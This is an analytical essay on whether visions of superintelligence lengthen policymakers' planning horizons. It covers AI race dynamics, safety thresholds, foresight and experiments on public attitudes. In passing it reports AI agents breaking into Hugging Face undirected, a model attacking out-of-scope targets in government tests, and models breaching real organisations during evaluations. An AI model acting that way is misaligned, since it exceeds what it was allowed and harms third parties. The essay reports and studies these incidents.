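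His question about China is still more useful than a refusal, because it can be answered. If American inspectors could confirm that China had paused, one of his reasons for not pausing would disappear. *AI 2027* describes several ways to check. Inspectors could make sure that both countries had switched off their AI chips, or engineers could fit the chips with tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are being used. Each country would suspect the other of hiding some chips. But a hidden site with 5% of a country's computing power could do AI research only about 5% as fast, so cheating would bring little advantage at first. In the story, the obstacle is political. The talks fail because neither government trusts the devices or wants to seem to give in.

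### Marcus's "own goal"

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Gary Marcus makes a broader version of Gyges's complaint. ("Doomer" is a common, usually unfriendly word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) He argues that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. In his account, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped them become rich by announcing that language models were about to change the world. They also seemed more believable than the companies because they were nominally independent. Officials in Washington listened and came to think that the country's survival depended on language models.

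Marcus's main example is a dispute between Amodei and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. As Marcus tells it, Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth then turned to Altman, who signed a contract Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says doomers spent years imagining disobedient machines and never considered what the people running the government would do with a technology they had heard was "the hinge of history".

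By Marcus's own account, Hegseth got what he wanted by going to a willing competitor, although Marcus writes that governments have taken the technology "by force". A race weakens restraint because a rival can supply what one company refuses to. Anthropic lost a customer when Amodei refused, but his refusal did little to prevent the military from using AI.

It is much less clear that the doomers caused the dispute. Marcus says only that Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part" because of hype that doomers had often made worse. AI companies and their investors had been making the same claims with far more money behind them, and a military that competes with China would have wanted capable AI anyway. To show that the doomers' warnings made a difference, Marcus would need evidence that officials acted on them and would otherwise have acted differently. Vance's remarks are a small piece of such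 evidence, though Marcus doesn't use them.

His essay also includes a list of technical objections that he wrote in the summer of 2025, when he thought that AGI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test". Later results have overtaken some of them:

- Marcus said that language models struggled with reasoning and unfamiliar situations. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported a score of 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best score in March had been about 0.5%.
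- He described the models' programming as apprentice-level work, like autocomplete. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it added to its own software in May, though nobody outside the company has checked this figure.
- He could hardly find a field in which language models acted without human intervention. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone directing the attack.

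Marcus's other objections have held up better. He wrote that scientists can use AI without the AI becoming a scientist. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Marcus also complained that language models can't reliably judge how likely their own beliefs are to be true, and none of these findings shows that they can. He doubted that anyone would solve all of the problems within 24 to 36 months, and the 24-month mark isn't until the summer of 2027.

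These results weaken his claim that the doomers oversold AI, but don't refute his claim that the doomers sped up its development. Accurate warnings can cause a race just as exaggerated ones can. A general who hears that a new technology will decide the next war will want it more if later tests suggest that this may be true.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, people were also using the prediction of decisive power to argue for restraint. The *AI 2027* team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it does recommend. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, leaving a decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power more widely. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen as wanting the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Vance's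 question is central to the proposal, which calls for a "verified slowdown" in several countries and doesn't rely on America stopping alone.

In 2026, the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also called for slower development. Amodei wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves "across the industry", the process Good had predicted. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally.

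Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, September 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

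An embedded evaluator doesn't slow a company down, so the first step is much smaller than the title of Amodei's essay suggests, but it could make the second step possible. Two companies that want to slow down together need to know that neither is cheating, and each is more likely to believe an outsider who works in the other's offices than the other's public statements. Evaluators would help most if they confirmed what precautions a company was taking without revealing how capable its next AI system was, because knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

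The vision was only part of the reason for these promises. Amodei had believed in very powerful AI for years without proposing such a plan, and his essay came two months after the Hugging Face break-in. But the vision affected what he asked for. He wanted companies and governments to control the speed of progress, whereas someone who saw the break-in as an ordinary security failure would have asked for better security.

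President Trump rejected Amodei's conclusion that the builders of superintelligence should slow down. Within days of the essay, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Axios, September 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, September 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which adopted the visionaries' word for the technology. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, September 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

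Trump went a little further with China. After he met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). If an AI escapes in one country, officials there can now warn the other government before it mistakes the damage for an attack. But neither government can use the channel to inspect the other's data centres, so Vance's question remains unanswered.

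## Whether long-range visions make decision-makers plan further ahead

Supporters' main argument for long-range visions is that a vivid account of a distant danger gets leaders to start on safeguards that take years to build. Two presidents can agree at a summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but a system for inspecting each other's data centres would take far longer to build and staff. If the governments wait until they need the inspections, they will get them too late.

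### Lead times

Suppose a safeguard takes L years to build, and leaders act only on dangers they expect within H years, which is their planning horizon. They start building H years before the danger arrives and finish L years after they start. If L is greater than H, protection arrives

L − H

years late.

If a safeguard takes eight years to develop and a dangerous kind of AI will arrive in 2040, leaders who plan four years ahead will start in 2036 and finish in 2044, four years too late. Those who plan ten years ahead will start in 2030 and finish in 2038, two years early. Planning thirty years ahead would give no more protection, and leaders would have to design the safeguard before anyone knew much about the AI.

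Leaders also need a roughly correct date. If those with the ten-year horizon expect the AI in 2045, they start in 2035 and finish in 2043, three years late. Governments can also reduce the delay without looking further ahead by shortening L, for example by keeping trained inspectors on staff before they are needed.

Laws have long lead times too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans took effect in February 2025. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis, of the University of Waikato, note that many public policies concern events decades away, but that people tend to think of a much nearer time when they think about the future spontaneously.

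### Discounting

Few leaders ignore everything beyond a fixed year. More often they give a harm less weight the further away it is, which economists call discounting. At a discount rate of r a year, a harm of 100 that will happen in 20 years counts today as

100/(1 + r)^20.

A harm valued at 100 that occurs in 20 years counts as 38 today when discounted at 5% a year, and as 82 at 1%. If a safeguard that prevented the harm cost 60, a leader who discounted at 1% would buy it, but one who discounted at 5% would not.

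A vision might make a leader more patient, but it might also change how likely she thinks a harm is. Suppose she discounts the future at 5% a year and sees a 10% chance of a harm of 100 units in 20 years. Today, that risk counts as 3.8 units. If she becomes more patient and discounts at 1%, it counts as 8.2. If she still discounts at 5% but comes to believe the chance is 30%, it counts as 11.3. Visions of superintelligence mostly work in the second way, by presenting something enormous as likely. Researchers have mostly tested the first, by trying to make people care more about a future whose dangers they already accept.

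### Speaking for people not yet born

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed that some of the people making a decision should act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate on behalf of those who will live with the result. Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and their colleagues tested this in 2014 on students in Japan. The students were put in groups of three, and each chain of five groups represented successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options. For the first group, Option A paid 3,600 yen but reduced what the next group could earn by 900 yen. Option B paid 2,700 yen and let the next group earn as much as the first could have. In some chains, one student in each group had to speak for the later groups, although that student's own pay still came from the present group's choice.

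*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which 60% of the groups with a representative of future generations chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the groups without one. The representatives also seem to have persuaded others. More than half of the ordinary members in their groups favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the students in groups with no representative. But the 60 groups belonged to only 12 chains, and each group could see what the earlier ones had chosen, so the experiment gives less evidence than 60 separate decisions would. The students acting as representatives may also have played the part because a professor had asked them to.

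Later experiments tested people without pressure from someone else in the room. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), people made the choice alone. Some first imagined belonging to the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one. Kuo and colleagues report that this made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option.

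Kuo and colleagues then tested the idea on a real policy, a carbon tax, in an online survey in Taiwan at the end of 2021. Half of the respondents answered five open questions that led them to imagine future generations and take their part. These respondents were 11% more likely to prefer a carbon tax to a scheme without one, though nobody had to pay the tax. Results elsewhere have varied. In Bangladesh, the same exercise changed decisions in the countryside but had little effect in cities. In another experiment, it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

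Participants in these experiments took on a role, which demands more of people than reading a vision of AI does. They also knew how much their choice would harm the next group, because the experimenters had told them the sums of money or projected emissions involved. A minister who reads about superintelligence first has to decide whether to believe it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for giving someone in a meeting the job of speaking for the future than for publishing visions.

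### Picturing the future

Psychologists have run many experiments in which people imagine a future event in detail and then choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Across 48 articles, imagining the event made people more willing to wait, by a bit under half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. It worked best when the imagined event was pleasant, vivid and connected with the choice. A visionary who wants to make people patient should therefore describe a future they would enjoy and connect it with a decision they can make now. An essay about the end of disease describes an enjoyable future but often doesn't connect it with a present decision.

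The effect can shrink outside the laboratory. *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* reports four studies in which people who saw realistic computer images of their older selves became more inclined to accept later rewards over immediate ones. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023), in *Saving for retirement*, tested the idea with 48,853 people who had retirement accounts in Mexico. For a month, half of them received messages inviting them to take a selfie and see it aged by about 20 years. The other half received ordinary reminders to save. In the first group, 1.7% made a one-time contribution, compared with 1.5% in the second, a difference of 57 people.

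Even that result should be treated with caution. Before the experiment, Robalino and colleagues had named two main outcomes: whether people signed up for regular deposits and whether they made any voluntary contribution. They found no significant effect on either, and they added one-time contributions as a separate outcome afterwards. The messages cost so little that they were probably still worth sending. But although more than a quarter of the people invited were curious enough to take a selfie and see their future selves, hardly any of them saved more.

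Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a vision more directly in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They gave American parents two accounts of the year 2050, one in which the world had done little about climate change and one in which it had acted. Some parents read a dry policy report, others read the same content as letters from a person living in 2050, and a third group read letters that an AI had written in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age and location. Both kinds of letter made parents more concerned about future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

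The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Letters from one's own child raised donations by an estimated four percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of two points to a rise of ten. Powdthavee and colleagues also analysed only the 1,654 parents who had opened both accounts. More parents did so in the report group than in either letter group, so the three groups may have differed in more than what they read. Still, the letters were vivid, personal and about a danger that most scientists accept. If they changed parents' feelings but not their choices, an essay about superintelligence is less likely to change choices, at least among readers who have only a few minutes for it.

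There is little direct evidence about AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with training or work experience in machine learning rated their agreement with statements before and after a short reading. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) None of the readings significantly changed their views on AI as a priority. But experts who already have opinions are hard to persuade, and a short text is a weak substitute for a book like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The result also doesn't show whether the readings affected how far ahead participants planned.

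*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) has a design better suited to the question. It describes an experiment that gave some German tax advisers information about AI and measured the effect on their employment plans and financial expectations. Researchers could similarly give half of a group of officials a scenario about AI in 2035, then ask the whole group what they would fund this year. Without such an experiment, the claim that AI visions lengthen planning horizons depends on studies of other subjects, namely pensions, taxes and trees.

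### Why politicians don't look further ahead

Knowing what limits leaders' time horizons helps in judging whether a vision could extend them. In 2018 the political scientists Koskimaa and Rapeli asked about 700 Finnish members of parliament, senior officials, party staff and interest-group leaders what had shortened the time horizon of politics and what had lengthened it (*Tulevaisuuteen katsova päätöksenteko Suomessa*, "Future-oriented decision-making in Finland", 2020).

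| What affects the time horizon | Share who said it had done so somewhat or a lot |
|---|---|
| Shortened by hectic politics and a changing agenda | 80% |
| Shortened by complex problems and an uncertain future | 76% |
| Shortened by the distance of problems | 66% |
| Shortened by voters | 58% |
| Lengthened by international organisations and agreements | 73% |
| Lengthened by the European Union | 72% |
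| Lengthened by researchers, including think tanks | 65% |

A vision that tells a good story can make a distant problem feel close, but it can only add to a crowded agenda. It could also reduce or increase uncertainty. A minister who hears one expert predict extinction and another call the idea absurd is likely to become less certain. The best support for visions in Koskimaa and Rapeli's survey is the credit respondents gave to researchers, but this applies much more to the steady work of universities and research institutes than to manifestos. Asked what would help, 79% of respondents chose more resources for research and evidence in preparing policy.

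The survey records what Finnish policymakers believe about their own work, and they may prefer blaming the media and the pace of events to blaming themselves. In *How can democracies become more future-oriented?*, Rapeli (2021) also reports that only 22% of them thought a commissioner for the future would do much for long-term policy, and 20% thought the same of hearing citizens more often, for example through citizen panels. Rapeli asked citizens the same questions about the future and found them more short-sighted than policymakers, but described both groups as "(surprisingly) future-oriented". If leaders already care about the distant future, a vision that urges them to care more will not remove what keeps them from planning further ahead.

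That obstacle may be politicians' beliefs about what voters want. *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) reports a survey, repeated over three years, that gave more than 1,500 elected politicians a local problem with short-term and long-term solutions. Their choices depended strongly on whether they believed voters focus on the short or the long term, and on the long-term solution's upfront cost. Contrary to the usual theory, the nearness of the next election made no detectable difference.

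Politicians who expect voters to punish long-term spending may be worrying too much. In *Does it pay to think about the future?*, Lindholm, Rapeli and von Schoultz (2023) compared candidates' survey answers about investing in the future with the votes they won in Finland's 2019 parliamentary election. Candidates who favoured sacrifice for the future neither gained nor lost much support. However, fewer than a third of candidates answered the survey, and voters may not have known their views.

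A vision could therefore lead a politician to plan further ahead without changing her own view of the future. If she noticed that enough voters had come to care about the dangers of advanced AI, preparing for those dangers would seem less risky to her. This route is slower than persuading a minister directly, and it fails if the vision only alarms or bores the public.

### Foresight in government

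Many governments already employ people to think about the distant future. They call this work foresight, an organised way of exploring how events could go so that officials can prepare for several possibilities. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), commissioned by the British Government Office for Science, covers eight countries and draws on interviews and a workshop with practitioners.

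The school, which advises organisations on foresight and so has an interest in promoting it, reported a "limited evidence base" on what foresight achieves. Policymakers told its researchers that they valued the work, but nobody could easily trace a change in policy to a particular exercise, partly because the benefits come years later, when many other things have changed as well. Governments have paid for foresight for decades without finding out whether it works.

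The school's own examples illustrate the difficulty. It points out that Singapore, which has one of the longest traditions of foresight in government, recovered from the global financial crisis faster than other countries. Singapore is also rich and has an unusually capable civil service, either of which could explain the recovery. The school also describes the Mont Fleur exercise of 1991–92, in which South Africans from across the political spectrum wrote scenarios for the next ten years as apartheid was ending. They used the newspapers to publicise the scenario they hoped for, a future of democracy and inclusive growth.

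Mont Fleur resembles an AI vision more closely than the laboratory experiments do, because it was a public story about a country's future, meant to influence that future. But political rivals wrote it together, and the school considers such involvement one of the best ways to make policymakers feel that a plan is their own. The chief executives who write about AI mostly present officials with a finished vision instead of involving them in writing it.

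Pandemics are strong evidence that foreseeing a danger is not enough to make governments prepare for it. According to the School of International Futures, many foresight exercises had identified pandemics as a major risk before COVID-19, but governments failed to act on the warnings or keep their attention on them. The warnings came early enough (H was long enough), but work on the safeguard never began, or began and then stopped. Officials can read about a danger and list it as a risk without making anyone responsible for it.

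Legislation can help decision-makers plan further ahead, though less than its supporters might hope. Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 aims to make public bodies consider people who are not yet born. *Foresight for sustainable development and well‑being governance in Wales*, a Welsh Government study based on 35 interviews and trials with three policy teams, found that the Act had made foresight more visible and created demand for it. The government's long-term transport and Welsh language strategies both drew on foresight work. But the practice remained piecemeal, partly because officials lacked time and training. The researchers also looked at other governments and concluded that dedicated foresight staff can keep the work going during an emergency. Demos Helsinki's *Towards long-term governance* reports gaps in skills and capacity even in Finland, a pioneer in the field.

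Foresight teams give ministers several futures to prepare for but seldom excite anyone, while AI visionaries excite people about one future without saying which department should act on it. The British response to AI in 2023 had elements of both approaches.

### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a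 declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The order of events suggests that the statement helped, but the British government was already acting on AI. In April it had promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models, so the statement can't have caused that. Sunak had also met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May, and ChatGPT had been a sensation for months. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify and given it its subject. But it contained no date and no proposal, so officials who agreed with it still had to decide what to do.

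Their decisions were more useful than the declaration. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which hired researchers to test new models, and the governments at Bletchley commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both were useful even if the warnings about extinction were wrong. Both also shortened L for later safeguards, because a government that already employs people who can test a model doesn't have to find them during a crisis.

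Political interest faded faster than the institutions did. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "action". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in the same month, but the staff kept testing models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports their results for an early version of OpenAI's flagship model. With OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model. Britain could run those tests in 2026 because it had started hiring in 2023. This is the best example so far of a warning about AI's future, along with several other causes, leading a government to prepare in time.

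### Safety thresholds written in advance

In 2023, AI companies began planning for dangerous models by setting safety thresholds. A safety threshold describes in advance an ability that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" on risks such as cyberattacks. No model then came near the top level, so the companies were planning for models they had only imagined. Some of what they imagined came from the tradition of Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, since both documents include fears of a model that acts on its own or improves itself.

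Writing a threshold early means that a company decides what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished product it wants to sell, and that engineers know what they need to protect against. But the company also needs to work out what safeguards the danger requires. OpenAI had not specified these for its Critical level by April 2025, sixteen months after it defined the danger. The version of its framework published that month said OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

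OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated a model as "High" in cyber risk for the first time, as a precaution. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level about seven months later. If OpenAI had waited for the High rating before starting work on a safeguard that took a year, the safeguard would have arrived about five months after the model reached Critical.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra would reach the Critical level of cybersecurity risk (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also stopped part of its training of new models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra its first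 model at the Critical cyber level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, September 2026). Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The threshold seems to have affected what OpenAI did, because the company slowed down, announced that Astra had crossed it and restricted the abilities responsible. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, when the company had not yet rated any model as Critical. A company frightened by that break-in would have tightened its controls even without a framework, so it's hard to say how much the planning of 2023 contributed. It probably contributed most to the details of the response, since OpenAI already had a category for a model like Astra and outsiders could ask whether the company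 was following its own rules.

Anthropic, by contrast, weakened its policy in February 2026. The original version committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, February 2026) reported the change. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this behaviour, because in it a company can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

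A promise about a distant event is cheap to make. Suppose that in 2023 a company thought there was a 10% chance that it would ever have to pause, and that a pause would cost it $10 billion. The expected cost of the promise was then $1 billion. If more capable models raise that chance to 90% by 2026, the expected cost rises to $9 billion, with nothing else changed. Long-range planning thus leads companies to make commitments when they cost little, and companies have the strongest reason to drop them just as they begin to matter. When Anthropic made its pledge, it could have foreseen the problem it can now cite in its defense, that stopping alone would only leave the lead to less careful companies.

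The contrast between the two companies is smaller than it looks, because both paused work after something had gone wrong. OpenAI was responding to a model it had already built, whereas Anthropic was rewriting a rule about future models. But Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the pledge. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests.

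Finnish policymakers mostly credited long planning horizons to treaties and the European Union, whose rules a single government can't easily undo. A company, however, can rewrite its own safety policy at any time. Visions of superintelligence probably helped lead companies to write safety thresholds early, but the companies still needed someone outside to hold them to those thresholds. Several of the 2026 proposals to pace AI development, including the one for embedded evaluators, were attempts to provide that outside accountability.

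### When the predicted date is very near

Many recent visions of AI are hardly long-range. *AI 2027* put superintelligence less than three years after its publication. A date that close can make leaders act because it falls within the period they already plan for. A minister who plans four years ahead may act on a threat she expects in 2029, though she will ignore one she expects in 2040. She still plans only four years ahead, so she will order only the safeguards she can have ready by 2029.

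A prediction that superintelligence is near may leave a country worse prepared than if its minister had never heard it. Suppose that in 2026 a government is about to start an eight-year programme to train inspectors and build a system for monitoring AI chips. The minister then becomes convinced that superintelligence will arrive in 2029, and cancels the programme because it would finish too late. In 2030, when nothing decisive has happened, her successor revives it, and it is ready in 2038. If dangerous AI arrives in 2036, the programme will be two years late, whereas the original would have been ready in 2034.

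Discounting leads to the same problem. A patient leader who discounts at 1% a year counts a harm of 100 in 20 years as 82. If she comes to believe that each year there is a 10% chance that AI will transform the world so completely that present plans stop mattering, the chance that her plan still matters after 20 years is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and she counts the harm as only 10. An impatient leader who discounts at 5% and has never heard of AGI would still count it as 38.

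Someone who expects superintelligence within three years can reply that, if the forecast is right, she is right to ignore later dates. Starting an eight-year project would then be a waste, and the money would do more good spent on testing models now. There is also no good measurement of how often near dates lead people to abandon long projects. The experiment with letters from 2050 gives a slight reason for concern, because both kinds of letter made the good future seem less likely to parents. But those letters described a year a generation away, and the parents had no long project to abandon.

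The reply is sound only if the predicted event would also be final. If everyone dies in 2030, as in one ending of *AI 2027*, inspectors who finish their training in 2034 will be too late to help. But if powerful AI arrives in 2029 and people are still living with it ten years later, as in Altman's gradual version of the singularity, a safeguard that comes five years late can still protect them from then on. A forecaster may have good evidence that very capable systems will arrive soon and much weaker evidence that the outcome will be final within months of their arrival. Readers who accept both claims will give up on long projects that the first claim alone would not rule out.

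Uncertainty about the date also favours keeping some long projects. Suppose a government can pay for one of two. Project A takes two years and provides a benefit of 10. Project B takes eight years and provides a benefit of 40, but only if dangerous AI has not arrived before it is finished. If there is a chance p that the AI arrives in three years, and it otherwise arrives in fifteen, project B is worth

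40(1 − p),

which is more than 10 as long as p is below 75%. At even odds, project B is worth twice as much as project A. A minister who has heard only that superintelligence is three years away will choose project A. A minister who has heard that it might be three years away and might be fifteen will want both, and if she can afford only one, she should choose the one that won't be ready until 2034.

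## How the public responds to predictions of AI catastrophe and abundance

Politicians who fear that voters will punish long-term spending might spend more on AI safety if they believed voters were worried about AI, and many voters say they are. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

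These answers are compatible, because people can believe that a predicted catastrophe is a real danger without ranking it above other problems, supporting rules to reduce it, or doing something about it themselves, such as writing to a legislator. Many people who believe it do none of these things, and a government can ignore a worry that most people share if hardly anyone votes on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

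People who keep using chatbots may still be sincere when they tell pollsters they worry about AI. Cancelling a subscription means giving up something useful without noticeably lowering the risk. Signing a petition is easier and might achieve more, so it is a better test of whether a prediction has moved someone to act.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The journal *Nature* took this view in a June 2023 editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident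 per ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have known that the risk was so low.

This is a good argument against ignoring extinction, but it doesn't show that people can worry about extinction without neglecting other harms. Price recommends attending to both. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether people do so. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

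Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants five headlines, each with a short introductory text, that portrayed AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so they asked about the two separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third.

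The existential headlines changed the ratings as follows:

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

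An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the correction guards against this.

Only one of the figures for immediate harm is negative, whereas all of them would be if extinction headlines distracted people from those harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, but the result narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger third experiment found a slight rise. Weighted equally, the two estimates average to a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which is weak support for distraction, although a small effect remains possible.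 Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop worrying about everything else. But participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas critics object to years of coverage. Rating scales also let people report more worry about every issue at once, but people can't spend more time on every issue. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for petitions and AI rules, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis only on the ratings.

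### Distraction in newsrooms, foundations and legislatures

Newspapers, foundations and legislatures can only cover, fund or debate a limited number of issues. If an editor replaces an article about biased hiring software with one about extinction, some readers never learn that the software is biased, even if no one becomes less worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing, so their test could not detect this kind of loss.

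Bareis (2026) claims in *Ask Me Anything* that after the release of ChatGPT, talk of an apocalypse silenced questions about who owns AI's infrastructure, models and data, and sidelined the danger of misinformation. Bareis, who also co-wrote the review of 81 academic papers on AI catastrophe, read 86 *New York Times* articles about chatbots from November 2022 to August 2024, along with company websites and statements by well-known technologists.

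The evidence for this is weak. Bareis interpreted the language of the articles but did not count how many covered each subject, so the study can't show whether coverage of present harms fell. One of Bareis's own examples suggests the opposite. In spring 2023, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns while an open letter asking companies to pause AI development was in the news.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A quarter mentioned bias or inequality, a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Classifying articles from 2023 by the same rules would show how coverage changed.

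Researchers would need to look at both the number and the share of articles that mention a given issue, because coverage of AI surged in 2023. Suppose a newspaper's AI coverage rose from 200 articles a year to 1,000, while the share that mentioned bias fell from 25% to 10%. The number mentioning bias would still double, from 50 to 100. Critics of extinction warnings could cite the smaller share, and defenders could cite the larger number.

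Funding for work on AI's present harms seems to have grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on such work.

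Governments' responses were more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous models. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic dangers. Bareis sees the influence of "doomsday apologists" in a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harms. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

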